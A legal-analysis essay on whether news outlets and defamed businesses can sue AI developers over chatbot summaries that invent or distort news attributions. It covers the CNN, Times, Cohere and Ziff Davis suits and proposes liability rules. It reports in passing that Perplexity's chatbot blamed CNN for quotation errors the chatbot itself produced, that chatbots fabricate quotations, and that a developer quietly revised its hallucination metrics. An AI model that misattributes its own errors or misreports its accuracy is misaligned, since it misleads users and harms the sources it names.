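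CNN's other example does concern its journalism. Perplexity's chatbot credited CNN with quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of the Arsenal soccer team, including "I burn every of blood this football to make it better." When the user asked why the quotations looked wrong, the chatbot suggested they came from a bad transcription, machine translation or copy-editing. CNN regards this as blaming it for an error by Perplexity's system.

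Perplexity argues that no reasonable user would think CNN had claimed that Arteta said these things. It adds that the chatbot described the quotations as apparently garbled and warned the user not to conclude that CNN was incompetent. But a user who accepted that explanation would still think the mistake was probably CNN's. Perplexity's stronger objection is that CNN offers only one such example and names nobody who thought worse of it. CNN has opposed the motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright litigation. Judge Preska does not appear to have decided this motion either.

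Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. *Citation frustration*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, highlights their complaint that logos, source panels and summaries can imply that the named source endorses an answer or that the answer is accurate. Nominative fair use allows a company to use only as much of a mark as it needs to identify the source, so a small text link is easier to defend than a logo at the top of a panel. Weld (2025), in *Perplexity Asks Judge To Toss User AI Output Claim*, reported that Perplexity's first motion in the case challenged only the claim over infringement in outputs, so it did not test this idea.

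Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has also won a ruling against Perplexity, but only on where the case can be heard. In August 2025 a New York federal court held that it had jurisdiction over Perplexity and that the publishers could bring their trademark claim there, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). Other publishers can cite that ruling if Perplexity tries to move their cases elsewhere.

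### Dilution and the problem of fame

An outlet suing for dilution does not have to prove that readers thought it had approved the output. In April 2025, a New York federal court allowed news organizations' dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein found the publishers' allegations of fame sufficient because they described long-running newspapers with national circulation, registered marks, millions of readers and many awards.

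Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, did less well before the same judge that December. It alleged that OpenAI's models inaccurately credited content to its publications, and it claimed that seven of its marks were famous. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, kept only the claim over Mashable. The law protects a mark "widely recognized by the general consuming public of the United States", and Stein distinguished a famous mark from a famous publication. Ziff Davis had said that Mashable did all its work "under the MASHABLE Mark" but had not said this about the other six, which include CNET, PCMag and IGN.

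This had more to do with how Ziff Davis wrote its complaint than with how well Americans know the names. Mashable averaged 12.9 million visitors a month, while at least one publication whose claim failed had 23.9 million. Better drafting might therefore save some of the claims, but it would not help a publication that is well known only to enthusiasts. Perplexity argues that this describes Wirecutter, which has 3.3 million email subscribers, and The Athletic, which has about 12 million subscribers. Congress amended the statute in 2006 to exclude marks with only "niche" fame, and Perplexity cites Budweiser, Camel and Barbie as the kind of household names it was meant to protect.

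A famous outlet still has to prove dilution. Blurring usually means that someone has put a famous name on an unrelated product, and the standard examples are Buick aspirin and DuPont shoes. An AI summary that names CNN is referring to CNN, so it is hard to see how it makes the name less distinctive. Tarnishment fits better because it covers linking a mark to shoddy goods, and a summary that attributes an invented story to CNN links its name to shoddy journalism.

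The statute also excludes nominative fair use, noncommercial use, and "all forms of news reporting and news commentary". Perplexity relies on all three exclusions against the Times. Its reliance on the news exclusion is in tension with its copyright defence in the same brief, where it stresses that only the user does anything between the question and the answer. The Times may reasonably ask who, on that account, is reporting the news.

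### What if the summary is distorted but the link is correct?

The Gazette's claim is less clear than those of the publishers suing Cohere, because it did write an article about the roofing firm, the AI summary links to that article, and only the words "has sued" are wrong. The table estimates how different outputs would fare under the reasoning in these cases. The last column assumes a famous newspaper, because the Gazette is not famous enough to claim dilution.

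| Output | Infringement or false designation of origin | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
| An entire invented article under the newspaper's name | Strong, on McMahon's reasoning | Plausible |
| An invented finding credited to the newspaper, which published nothing on the subject | Plausible, as with the Boppy lounger | Plausible |
| "Has sued", linked to the newspaper's article about a review | Weak, because the name refers to a real article | Uncertain |
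| A true but incomplete account, linked to the article | Weak, unless it looks like the full text | Weak |
| A faithful summary, linked to the article | Very weak | Very weak |

A trademark claim over a distorted summary is difficult because the link truthfully identifies the article that the system used. The developer can argue that it named the Gazette to refer to the Gazette's article and then described that article badly. A film critic who gets the plot wrong has not infringed the studio's trademark. The New York Times tries to overcome this problem by alleging that users believe Perplexity's outputs are correct and complete because the newspaper is their source. Many users probably do believe this, but trusting a summary because of its source is different from thinking that the source wrote or approved it.

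The Gazette would have a better claim if the summary put the false statement in quotation marks and attributed it to the newspaper. Readers would then believe that the Gazette had written it, as users of Command allegedly believed that the publishers had written its invented articles. Showing the newspaper's logo beside the quotation would also strengthen the claim.

The Times's own case may test whether an outlet can sue over a distorted account of a real article as well as over an invented one. Perplexity says that its answer about The Athletic drew on a real article, which readers could open through the link, and that the Times complains only of "outcomes not listed in the article". If so, that answer distorted a correctly linked source, whereas the Boppy answer was invented. Judge Preska could allow the Wirecutter claim to continue and dismiss the Athletic claim, although she may not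 need to distinguish them if she decides the motion on other grounds.

The Lanham Act's separate false advertising provision covers false statements about another company's goods, which is closer to the Gazette's complaint. But it applies only to commercial advertising or promotion. A developer's claim that its summaries faithfully report the news might qualify, but an individual answer to a homeowner's question probably would not.

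Cohere also argued more generally that trademark law should not apply to products that consist of words. It relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited an old television series whose copyright had expired and sold the result as its own work, without crediting the makers of the original. The Court held that this was not a false designation of origin, because the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the goods on sale, not whoever came up with their content.

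McMahon read *Dastar* as covering only reverse passing off, or selling someone else's work as one's own. The publishers accused Cohere of ordinary passing off, or selling one's own work as someone else's. Under her reading, a developer may violate this part of the Lanham Act if its system credits the Gazette with an article the Gazette never wrote, but does not violate it if the system repeats the Gazette's reporting without credit. Her reading is sensible because *Dastar* was about a missing credit, while a false credit can deceive buyers about who made what they are getting.

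*Dastar* is more of a problem for the Times's theory about omissions. The best older precedent for that theory is *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), in which the Monty Python comedy group objected that ABC had cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of its programmes. The federal appeals court in New York thought that presenting the cut version as the group's work probably violated the Lanham Act. How much of that reasoning survived *Dastar* is disputed. *Gilliam* also differs because ABC broadcast the programmes themselves, whereas readers expect a summary to leave things out. The Times's strongest example would therefore be an output that looks like a complete article but is missing paragraphs.

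### Could the outlet sue for defamation?

The sentence "The Harbor Gazette reported that the attorney general has sued the firm" is a false statement about the Gazette as well as about the firm. A company can sue over damage to its business reputation, and *Masson* confirmed that an invented quotation can injure the person who supposedly said it. The Gazette's claim would resemble Masson's, because the summary attributes to it a statement it did not make. Neither the Times nor CNN included a defamation claim in its suit against Perplexity.

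One difficulty is that the statement may not make the Gazette look bad. A homeowner who believes it thinks the newspaper broke an important story, and will think less of the newspaper only after learning that there was no lawsuit. Even then, the homeowner would be blaming it for one mistake, and all newspapers make mistakes. New York courts generally require proof of a specific financial loss when a statement accuses a professional of a single error, and a newspaper would struggle to show that it lost subscribers or advertisers because of one false credit.

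The claim is stronger when the false attribution makes the outlet look reckless or dishonest. Parents who knew about the recall and read that Wirecutter had praised the Boppy lounger would think its reviewers were dangerously careless, whether or not they doubted the chatbot. CNN's example is closer to defamation than most because the chatbot suggested that CNN had mangled the quotations. Perplexity would answer that it presented this as a guess, and courts are more reluctant to treat an obvious guess as a statement of fact.

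An outlet would also have to prove fault. A court might well consider The New York Times or CNN a public figure and require it to prove actual malice. A complaint that didn't lead to a correction would then matter as much as it does in Keene's case against Google. A small newspaper is more likely to count as a private party, which would need to prove only negligence. Fame is therefore a disadvantage here, unlike in dilution, where only the most famous outlets can sue.

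### English law on false attribution

English law makes it even harder for a newspaper company to win a defamation claim. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a business that trades for profit must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. An individual reporter only has to show serious harm to reputation, so a journalist might win a claim over a false story that a chatbot attributed to them, even if their employer could not.

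A reporter may also have a claim that doesn't require harm to reputation. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the politician Alan Clark used it against the Evening Standard, which had published a spoof of his diaries under a headline with his name and a photograph of him. The newspaper had named the real writer at the top of the column, but the High Court held that this did not do enough to correct the impression, and that a substantial number of readers would think Clark had written the column. Small disclaimers may therefore not protect developers from this kind of claim.

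Section 84 would suit a case like the one against Cohere, with a real journalist's byline above an invented article. It is much less useful against an ordinary AI summary, because the false credit must be attached to a literary work, and a single sentence may be too short to count as one. The words "according to the Harbor Gazette" also describe what the newspaper reported without naming it as the author of the summary. And a newspaper company would have trouble claiming to be the author of articles its reporters write.

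A journalist who claims that a developer communicated the work to the public must show that the developer knew, or had reason to believe, that the attribution was false. A complaint from the journalist would provide that knowledge for later outputs but not for the first one. The developer could also argue that a chatbot's private reply to one person is not a communication to the public, though that would be harder to claim about an AI Overview.

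The newspaper would have a better claim in passing off, on which Clark also won. It would have to prove that the public associates its name with its journalism, that the developer misrepresented something as coming from the newspaper or having its approval, and that this caused damage. A local newspaper could meet the first requirement in its own area without a registered trademark or national fame. But if a distorted summary linked to the correct article, the developer could object, as in the United States, that it had misdescribed the article without pretending that the newspaper wrote the summary.

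## Should faithful AI summaries get the protections given to accurate reporting?

When an AI summary accurately repeats a false newspaper article, the newspaper has little reason to sue over the use of its name. But the falsehood still harms the person it describes, who may sue both the developer and the newspaper. A human publisher in the developer's position would invoke the protections for accurate reporting. No court appears to have decided whether these cover AI summaries, so the answer depends on how well each protection's conditions fit what these systems do.

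### Summaries of official documents

The fair report privilege fits faithful AI summaries best. Its main conditions are an official source, clear attribution and a fair and accurate account, and none requires a human author. Suppose the attorney general does sue the roofing firm, and an AI summary reads, "In its complaint, the state alleges that the firm took deposits for roofs it never built." In a state whose privilege covers court filings, that sentence meets all three conditions, even if the firm later proves that it built every roof. New York's version, section 74 of the Civil Rights Law, is absolute, according to NYPPL's *Suing for alleged defamation following the publication of an article* (2019), so a developer there could keep its protection even after learning that the allegation was false.

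An AI summary is most likely to lose this defence by failing to credit its source properly. A New York judge held in *Smartmatic USA Corp. vs. Fox Corporation* (2025) that anyone who pleads the defence must identify the official proceeding, which a developer cannot do if it has no record of what its system read. Under *Dameron*, readers must also be able to see that the credit covers the disputed passage. *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) observes that AI Overviews list their sources at the end of the text, not beside the passages they support. A row of links under a paragraph may therefore not be enough, and naming the complaint in the sentence itself would be safer.

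Two pending suits may test the accuracy condition. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of selling unregistered crypto tokens and misleading investors. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rule but left the fraud allegations undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled, accepting a $100,000 penalty without admitting the allegations. He is now suing Google and X over AI summaries, including one from X's Grok chatbot that attributed a conclusion of securities fraud to both the SEC and a federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy comments that the attribution seems true for the SEC but wrong for the court. If so, X could claim the privilege for telling users what the SEC alleged, but not for telling them that a judge had agreed. In *Howell*, the Massachusetts court refused to excuse a similar mistake about a charge that officials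 had not upheld.

Sometimes the system reads a newspaper's account of an official document instead of the document. News organizations have claimed the privilege for such second-hand reports. Fox published an article that relied on the New York Post's coverage of a Housing Court dispute, and the defendants in the resulting suit in the New York courts invoked section 74. A developer could do the same when its system summarizes a Gazette article about the state's complaint, but this would be risky because a court compares the summary with the complaint. If the Gazette had misread the complaint, a faithful summary of its article would be an inaccurate report of the proceeding.

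### Summaries of ordinary news stories

The other protections rarely fit a summary of an ordinary news story. The distributor rule covers someone who only delivers another person's words, and a system that writes a summary does more than that. Neutral reportage requires a serious charge by a prominent accuser against a public figure, which rules out most reports about a local roofer. The *Smartmatic* judge also dismissed Fox's neutral reportage defences because New York does not recognize the privilege.

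In English law, the public interest defence in section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, but nobody at the company has read the AI's answer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) suggests that qualified privilege, an older defence, might help developers, but warns that ascribing subjective intention to an AI system carries "enormous interpretative difficulties".

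A developer could make a stronger case under the wire service defence, arguing that its system relied on a reputable newspaper, that nothing in the story looked wrong, and that the system could not have checked the facts before answering. But the defence covers only reproducing a news agency's dispatch. A system that displays a licensed Associated Press story word for word comes close to doing that, while one that paraphrases the Harbor Gazette does not. Like the radio station, the paraphrasing system's developer would probably have to argue instead that it was reasonable to trust the Gazette.

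No existing protection covers a summary that distorts its source, because each requires an accurate account or an exact copy. A developer whose system changes "is reviewing complaints" to "has sued" could still win if the firm bringing the claim failed to prove fault or harm.

### Journalists who repeat an AI summary

Suppose a radio reporter reads in an AI Overview that the attorney general has sued the roofing firm, and repeats it on air. Bernie Rhodes, a media lawyer quoted in The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025), compares this kind of situation to a newspaper's use of wire service copy. According to the article, it is unclear whether journalists can claim the wire service defence when they rely on a tool known to make mistakes.

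Faithful AI summaries probably cannot get these protections in most cases, because the defence depends on the source's reputation for accuracy. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat its output as their only source of facts. Marc Fuller, a lawyer writing for the Dallas Bar Association (2026), cites a Stanford study in which even legal AI tools that draw on a database of documents gave false outputs almost 20% of the time. In *Inevitable Errors* (2025), the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves would treat users who negligently spread such falsehoods like "incompetent or unscrupulous journalists" repeating an unreliable source.

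But a story does not lose the defence just because software wrote it. Browning (2026) reports in *Libel by Chatbot?* that the Associated Press's AI tools generate about 40,000 stories a year, including thousands on company earnings. A local newspaper that prints one relies on the agency, which chose the software and issued the story under its own name, so the newspaper's editor should still be able to claim the defence. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, tells users to check the output themselves.

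Browning also describes an AI-generated summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published in May 2025. Only five of the fifteen books existed. Looking up a book title takes seconds, so if the list had defamed someone, the newspapers would have had trouble showing that they took reasonable care.

A private firm could make the same argument against the radio reporter. A public figure, who must prove actual malice, would need to show that the reporter noticed a warning sign, such as a dead link. The reporter can avoid much of this risk by opening the link and reading the article. If the Gazette does report a lawsuit, the reporter can credit the Gazette and defend the decision to trust it, without relying on the AI summary.

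Fuller expects that even if suits against developers keep failing, claims against people who repeat AI output could multiply, because they fit existing law more naturally. He adds that disputes over fault often require expensive discovery, so a journalist may win and still face large legal bills.

### Arguments for extending protection

Readers gain from accurate summaries, and most newspaper articles that a system might summarize are true. If developers risk liability whenever an article is false, they may stop summarizing the true ones too. Volokh makes a version of this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*. An AI answer can be a useful first attempt at research, much as a neighbour's report of suspected child abuse gives the police somewhere to start. The law protects such reports even when they are mistaken, because the police will investigate.

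Volokh considers this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity but rejects it because many users never investigate. A patient who reads a fabricated quotation about a doctor's malpractice will choose another doctor. Volokh also doesn't think the law should blame the patient. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, he imagines a notoriously unreliable gossip paper that falsely claims the Miami Herald reported a doctor's conviction for child molestation. He argues that libel law does not shift responsibility from the paper to the readers who believe it.

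His objection is weaker against faithful summaries because they tell readers what a newspaper reported, while fabricated quotations give readers nothing of value. But the homeowner who reads a faithful summary of a false article may still hire another roofer without checking, so the benefit to readers does not justify unconditional protection.

Another argument is that the press already has this freedom. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that AI output should have as much First Amendment protection as The New York Times. In The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*, Rhodes uses the comparison to argue for liability, saying that generative AI creates content just as traditional media do and should face the same liability for errors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026)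 also argues that the law is the same whether a person composed a statement, copied it from a wire service or generated it with code.

Treating developers like the press would give them the fair report privilege, and there is no good reason to deny it to them. They would still have no general right to repeat the Harbor Gazette's reporting, because the radio station has no such right. Protecting AI summaries of ordinary news would give developers more protection than the press has, and anyone who proposes it should explain why the station would not deserve the same.

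It is also unclear whether developers can use the procedures that protect the press. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants seek early dismissal of suits that threaten speech on public issues. OpenAI and Google did not use these laws in Walters and Wolf River, and instead tried to move the cases to federal court. *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* (Vu, 2025) takes this as a sign that nobody yet knows whether AI output counts as protected speech under these laws.

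The last argument is that if the republication rule makes a developer liable for every false statement its system repeats, the developer must in effect vouch for every newspaper it summarizes. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* applies a warning from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which established the actual malice rule. The Supreme Court thought errors were inevitable in free debate and wanted to leave speakers "breathing space" so that fear of damages would not silence them.

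Lidsky and Daves would extend that space to AI fabrications. Developers would have to warn users about errors and keep search records for a limited time, and courts would treat them as distributors, like booksellers. The proposal may be influential because Lidsky is helping to write the new Restatement of defamation law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025) mentions. But it would protect distortions too much. As distributors, developers would generally escape liability the first time a summary falsely said someone "has sued", even if a simple check against the fetched page would have caught the error.

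The fault requirement already gives American developers much of the protection they need for faithful summaries, since relying on a careful newspaper is not usually negligent. Liability for a source's errors is a more serious burden in England, Canada and Germany, where claimants can often succeed without proving fault.

### Arguments against extending protection

Browning questions whether defamation law fits AI at all, because the law assumes "a real, human speaker with a real, human state of mind". A human editor who knows the town might notice that the Gazette has named the wrong roofer and hold the story, but software may repeat the mistake before anyone at the company has a chance to notice it.

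This objection does not apply to an absolute fair report privilege, because belief is irrelevant under it. Where belief matters, *Law Proofing the Future* looks for fault in a person's design error or decision to keep publishing after learning that a statement is false. But a complaint comes too late for the customer who has already searched. This leaves a gap between AI systems and good editors, though many newspapers also reprint stories that no editor has examined closely.

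Volokh objects that existing privileges come with safeguards. Absolute privileges for complaints to official bodies usually depend on penalties for deliberate lies, a power to strike improper statements from the record, or a hearing at which the accused can respond. Qualified privileges apply only to particular audiences and purposes. An AI answer has none of these limits. But a court or legislature could attach safeguards to a new protection, and the fair report privilege already covers newspapers, which publish to the general public.

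Scale makes the lack of safeguards more serious. Volokh notes that an AI program can reach a wide audience "even if just one query at a time". Errors shown to that audience are also unusually damaging to a small business, because people who search for a roofer's name on Google are often about to hire one, unlike most newspaper readers. But a newspaper keeps the fair report privilege even if it has millions of readers, and scale also multiplies the benefit of accurate summaries. Scale is therefore a better reason to demand prompt correction than to refuse protection.

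Finally, the Gazette can correct its article while AI summaries of the old version remain. Volokh notes that nobody can make readers forget a false statement, and that they may forward it. Unlike a printed newspaper, though, an AI system can pick up the correction if it fetches the article again. The error is more likely to persist if the system keeps an old copy of the page or if the model learned the false version in training.

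### What a conditional protection could look like

Conditions could meet most of these objections. A developer would not be liable for repeating a false statement from a published source if it satisfied all five of the following:

1. The summary is faithful. It is no more damaging than the source and keeps any denial or qualification that would change a reader's conclusion.
2. A visible link beside the accusation names the source and leads to the page that contains it.
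3. Any words in quotation marks match the source.
4. The summary changes promptly when the source corrects or withdraws the statement.
5. The developer has not ignored a complaint supported by evidence that the statement is false.

The link has to be clear enough for an ordinary user to notice. *Great Disappearance Acts* describes how Perplexity repackaged a Forbes story and credited Forbes only through small "F" buttons. Such buttons should not qualify. A summary with a clear link must still meet the first condition, as Wolf River's allegations about Google's four citations illustrate.

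The quotation rule requires little of developers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggested in 2023 that developers check quotations against their training data or, if that proved infeasible, remove quotation marks from answers. A system that has just fetched the source needs neither measure, because it can check quotations against that source.

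The rule on complaints is the hardest to draft. If any complaint ended the protection, a dishonest roofer could remove true reports from AI summaries by sending Google a letter. A bare denial should therefore not end the protection, but a statement from the attorney general's office that no review exists should. The "reason to know" rule for booksellers is a sensible model. A developer that investigated and reasonably kept the summary would remain protected even if the summary proved wrong. The fair report privilege would still apply separately, so nobody would lose the existing freedom to report official allegations.

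An essay from the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposes that developers lose Section 230 immunity only if the claimant meets every condition on a list, including actual harm and the developer's unreasonable failure to act after notice. A developer whose system invented a quotation would keep that immunity until someone complained, whereas the five conditions above would give the invention no special protection.

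The table applies the five conditions to the four combinations of true and false articles with faithful and distorted summaries.

| Harbor Gazette article | AI summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True: the review exists | Faithful | The developer needs no protection, because nothing is false |
| False: the review concerns another firm | Faithful | Protected, unless the developer misses the Gazette's correction or ignores good evidence of the mistake |
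| True: the review exists | Distorted to "has sued" | Not protected |
| False: the review concerns another firm | Distorted to "has sued" | Not protected |

In the second row, the firm can still sue the Gazette. But if the Gazette has no money, the protection may leave the firm with no compensation for the harm done before anyone corrected the mistake. American developers would mainly gain a clearer rule and an earlier end to weak suits, since they would often win on the question of fault anyway. In countries without a fault requirement, the protection could decide the case.

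In the last row, the developer could argue that it should pay only for the additional harm caused by "has sued". Since its system introduced the distortion, the developer should have to show which losses would have happened anyway.

The five conditions could still protect an AI summary that faithfully repeated, and linked to, an anonymous forum post calling the roofer a thief. The protection should therefore cover only summaries of sources that a careful publisher would normally trust. The wire service defence's requirement of a recognized, reliable source is a starting point, though that category would have to include good local newspapers.

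### Who should have to prove that the summary was faithful?

The roofing firm may have only a customer's screenshot. If the firm repeats the search, Google may show different wording, and the Gazette may have changed its article since. The firm cannot find out which version of the page Google's system fetched, or whether it fetched the page at all.

The developer should therefore have to prove that its summary is faithful to the source if it wants the protection. The firm would still have to show that someone received the statement and, where American law requires it, that the statement was false. The developer would then produce the answer and the source text its system used. This would not reverse the burden of proving falsity, because whether the summary matches the article is a separate question from whether the attorney general is reviewing complaints.

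A developer without those records would lose the special protection and defend the case under the ordinary rules. Evidence that 98% of its summaries are faithful could not replace the records, because the firm's complaint might concern one of the other 2%.

Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep search records mainly so that plaintiffs can prove harm to their reputations. If the records included the source text, they would also help show whether a summary was faithful to it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* already advises AI companies to log prompts and outputs as evidence of good faith.

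Such records raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a company to store. Developers could limit this problem by keeping the answer and source text only when the answer makes a damaging claim about a named person or business, and deleting them once the deadline for suing has passed. For an AI Overview shown to thousands of people, Google would need only one copy of each version and a count of how many times it appeared. A private chatbot answer would need its own record, but the developer could store it without the rest of the conversation unless the prompt was in dispute.

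## How would each liability rule change what developers build?

Checking quotations, placing clear links and storing source text all cost money. A profit-seeking developer will pay for them only if it expects to lose more without them, and that depends partly on the liability rule. Courts and scholars have mostly argued over five:

- Immunity: the developer never pays for a false summary.
- Liability after notice: it pays only if it fails to act once someone has told it about the falsehood.
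- Negligence: it pays if it failed to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone complained.
- Strict liability: it pays for every defamatory falsehood, however careful it was.
- Conditional protection: it pays nothing for faithfully repeating a reputable source's mistake if it has met requirements such as a clear link and prompt correction. The ordinary rules apply to its other errors.

No country has applied any of these rules to AI summaries for long enough to show how developers respond, so most claims about their effects are predictions.

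### When is a one-cent check worth buying?

Suppose that one in 1,000 summaries accusing a named person or business of wrongdoing contains an error that does $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is then $5 a summary. If an automatic comparison with the source costs one cent and halves that harm, it prevents $2.50 of harm per summary. These numbers are hypothetical, but even if the check were a hundred times less effective, its benefit to society would still exceed its cost.

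But the developer saves only the damages it would otherwise have paid. The table assumes that each victim who recovers anything gets the full $5,000.

| Victims who recover | Expected damages per unchecked summary | Saved by the check | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.25 cents | No |
| 1 in 250 | 2 cents | 1 cent | It breaks even |
| 1 in 100 | 5 cents | 2.5 cents | Yes |
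| All | $5 | $2.50 | Yes |

Legal fees can make the check worth buying. If the developer also pays $20,000 in legal fees for each victim who recovers damages, the expected cost in the top row rises from half a cent to 2.5 cents. The check then saves 1.25 cents, so the developer buys it. Failed suits strengthen the incentive, because the developer has to pay to defend those too.

Few victims are likely to recover damages. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes Goldberg, an expert on tort law, who thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. Goldberg says a private person has a strong claim if they can prove that an employer turned them down because of a chatbot's false answer. But a private person who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames them, and doesn't know who else has seen the answer, will struggle to prove either causation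 or loss. The roofing firm is often in this second position, since customers who hire someone else rarely explain why.

Juries may reduce the amount further. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that when generative AI causes harm, mock jurors moved blame from the company deploying the system to its users and victims. In 24% of the study's records, they moved it to the victim only. The paper proposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any negligent party. That would help the firm if a jury blamed the homeowner for believing the summary, because Google can pay and the homeowner probably can't. It would not help if the jury blamed the firm itself, for example for failing to complain sooner.

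The developer also has to choose which summaries to check. If only one summary in a million does $5,000 of harm, the expected harm per summary is half a cent, and a one-cent check that halves it costs more than the harm it prevents. That rate may be closer to the real one for searches in general. A sensible developer would therefore use a cheap filter to find accusations against named people and pay to check only those.

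### What each rule encourages

The table gives the likely response of a developer that cares only about profit.

| Rule | Checking | Quoting | Linking | Declining to answer | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | As much as users will pay for | Whatever reads well | Enough to look trustworthy | Rarely, because users dislike it | When publicity is bad enough |
| Liability after notice | Little until someone complains | No special care until someone disputes a quotation | As under immunity | About people who have complained | Quickly, usually by blocking |
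| Negligence | Whatever an expert witness would call standard | Matched against the source, if that is standard | Links and warnings that show care | On sensitive subjects, if verdicts are unpredictable | Quickly, with records |
| Strict liability | Every check that saves more in damages than it costs | Exact, or not at all | Only if links reduce the harm | Often, about private people | Quickly |
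| Conditional protection | Every accusation against its source | Exact | Beside each accusation | When there is no reliable source | When the source changes or good evidence arrives |

#### Immunity

A developer with immunity owes no damages, so it will pay for the check only if accuracy attracts customers. To some extent it does. When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that within about three hours of the first version of its announcement, the company lowered Astra's reported rate from 4.2% to 2% and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes reflected its best estimates. The revisions suggest that OpenAI expects customers to pay attention to these figures.

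But the customer is the homeowner, not the roofing firm, and a homeowner who hires another roofer may never discover that the summary was wrong. Market pressure is therefore weakest for errors that harm someone other than the user.

Publicity fills part of the gap, as when Apple suspended its news summaries after the BBC complained. It is hard to know how often such responses work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries from AI incident databases. They caution that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that even one that was carried out may not have reduced the harm.

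Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, raise a different objection to immunity. Employers are responsible for what their human writers publish, so immunity for AI output would give them a reason to replace those writers with AI, even if the AI made more mistakes.

Section 230 gives immunity only for other people's information, which complicates developers' incentives. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a company may keep its immunity by copying a horrifying passage word for word, but lose it by training the model to write something less harmful. As a remedy, they suggest a lesser-known part of Section 230, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. They argue that a developer that would not otherwise be liable should not become liable for trying to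 remove falsehoods. They are less sure that this protection could cover replacement text the company wrote itself.

#### Liability after notice

Volokh's article "Large Libel Models?" proposes "notice and blocking", mainly for legal claims that require actual malice, because a complaint gives the company the necessary knowledge that a statement is false. In his sketch, reported by The Volokh Conspiracy, the developer does not change the language model but adds a filter that checks each answer against a table of known false statements before the user sees it. After the roofing firm proves that nobody has sued it, the developer adds the statement that the firm was sued to the table, and the filter checks for that statement in any wording.

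Volokh concedes that such a filter would block some innocent sentences and miss some libels, but argues that the developer need only take reasonable steps. A developer that claimed filtering was impractical would have to prove it. He notes that a model able to pass a bar exam can presumably recognize a person's name next to a claim of embezzlement. People who try to trick the filter are a minor problem, because the damage comes from ordinary users who search for a name and believe the answer.

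Volokh is inclined to make an exception when the system accurately reports a credible source and the person accused disputes what the source said. The developer would not have to investigate, so the roofing firm would have to persuade the Harbor Gazette to correct its article.

A notice rule is weak because preventing the first error saves the developer almost nothing. If one victim in ten complains in the earlier example, and each complaint costs $50 to handle, complaints cost half a cent per summary. The one-cent check would halve that cost, saving only a quarter of a cent, so the developer does better by waiting for complaints. If it always acts on them in time, it pays no damages, even though the nine in ten victims who don't complain have lost customers.

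The distributor rule that Lidsky and Daves propose would produce more warnings and better evidence, but not much more checking before the first complaint.

Henderson and colleagues doubt that notice and takedown suits generative AI, because a chatbot writes each answer afresh and there may be nothing to take down. They also worry that people will send unsupported complaints to suppress true reports, as some have done under copyright law. The first doubt has some support in Keene's allegation that a false claim about a life sentence reappeared about a year after his complaints.

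#### Negligence

For private figures, Volokh would add a negligence claim modelled on defective product design. The plaintiff would propose a reasonable alternative design, and the court would consider whether it was feasible and whether it would have made the product much less useful. One such design would recheck any answer that appears to accuse someone. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for American law professors with criminal convictions, it named one professor as having faced plagiarism allegations. He asked for details, and the model apologized and said it had found no such allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the developer could have the program ask that second question itself.

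A negligence rule also gives developers a reason to consider harm to other people's reputations. Volokh searched OpenAI's 100-page document on GPT-4, which discussed hate speech and self-harm in detail, and found no mention of libel. A court could treat a failure to consider a well-known risk as evidence of carelessness.

In the example, omitting a one-cent check that prevents $2.50 of harm looks plainly negligent. But the plaintiff still has to prove those figures, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Haynes Boone notes that the court relied on OpenAI's "great lengths to reduce hallucination" and its extensive warnings when it rejected Walters's claim of actual malice. Work on accuracy therefore helps a developer in court, but so does a warning that answers may be wrong, which costs nothing to add.

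Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley propose an objective test that would apply to every plaintiff. ChatGPT had once falsely reported that Lemley was liable for stealing trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about the subject. They think it makes no sense to ask what an AI intended, and would hold a company liable only if it had not designed its system using standard practices for reducing false speech. Companies that followed an agreed list would have a safe harbour. Their suggestions include these:

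- Search engines should not use purely generative tools when they claim to identify things on the internet.
- Developers should use human feedback in training.
- Developers should respond to notice of persistent errors, with safeguards against false complaints.
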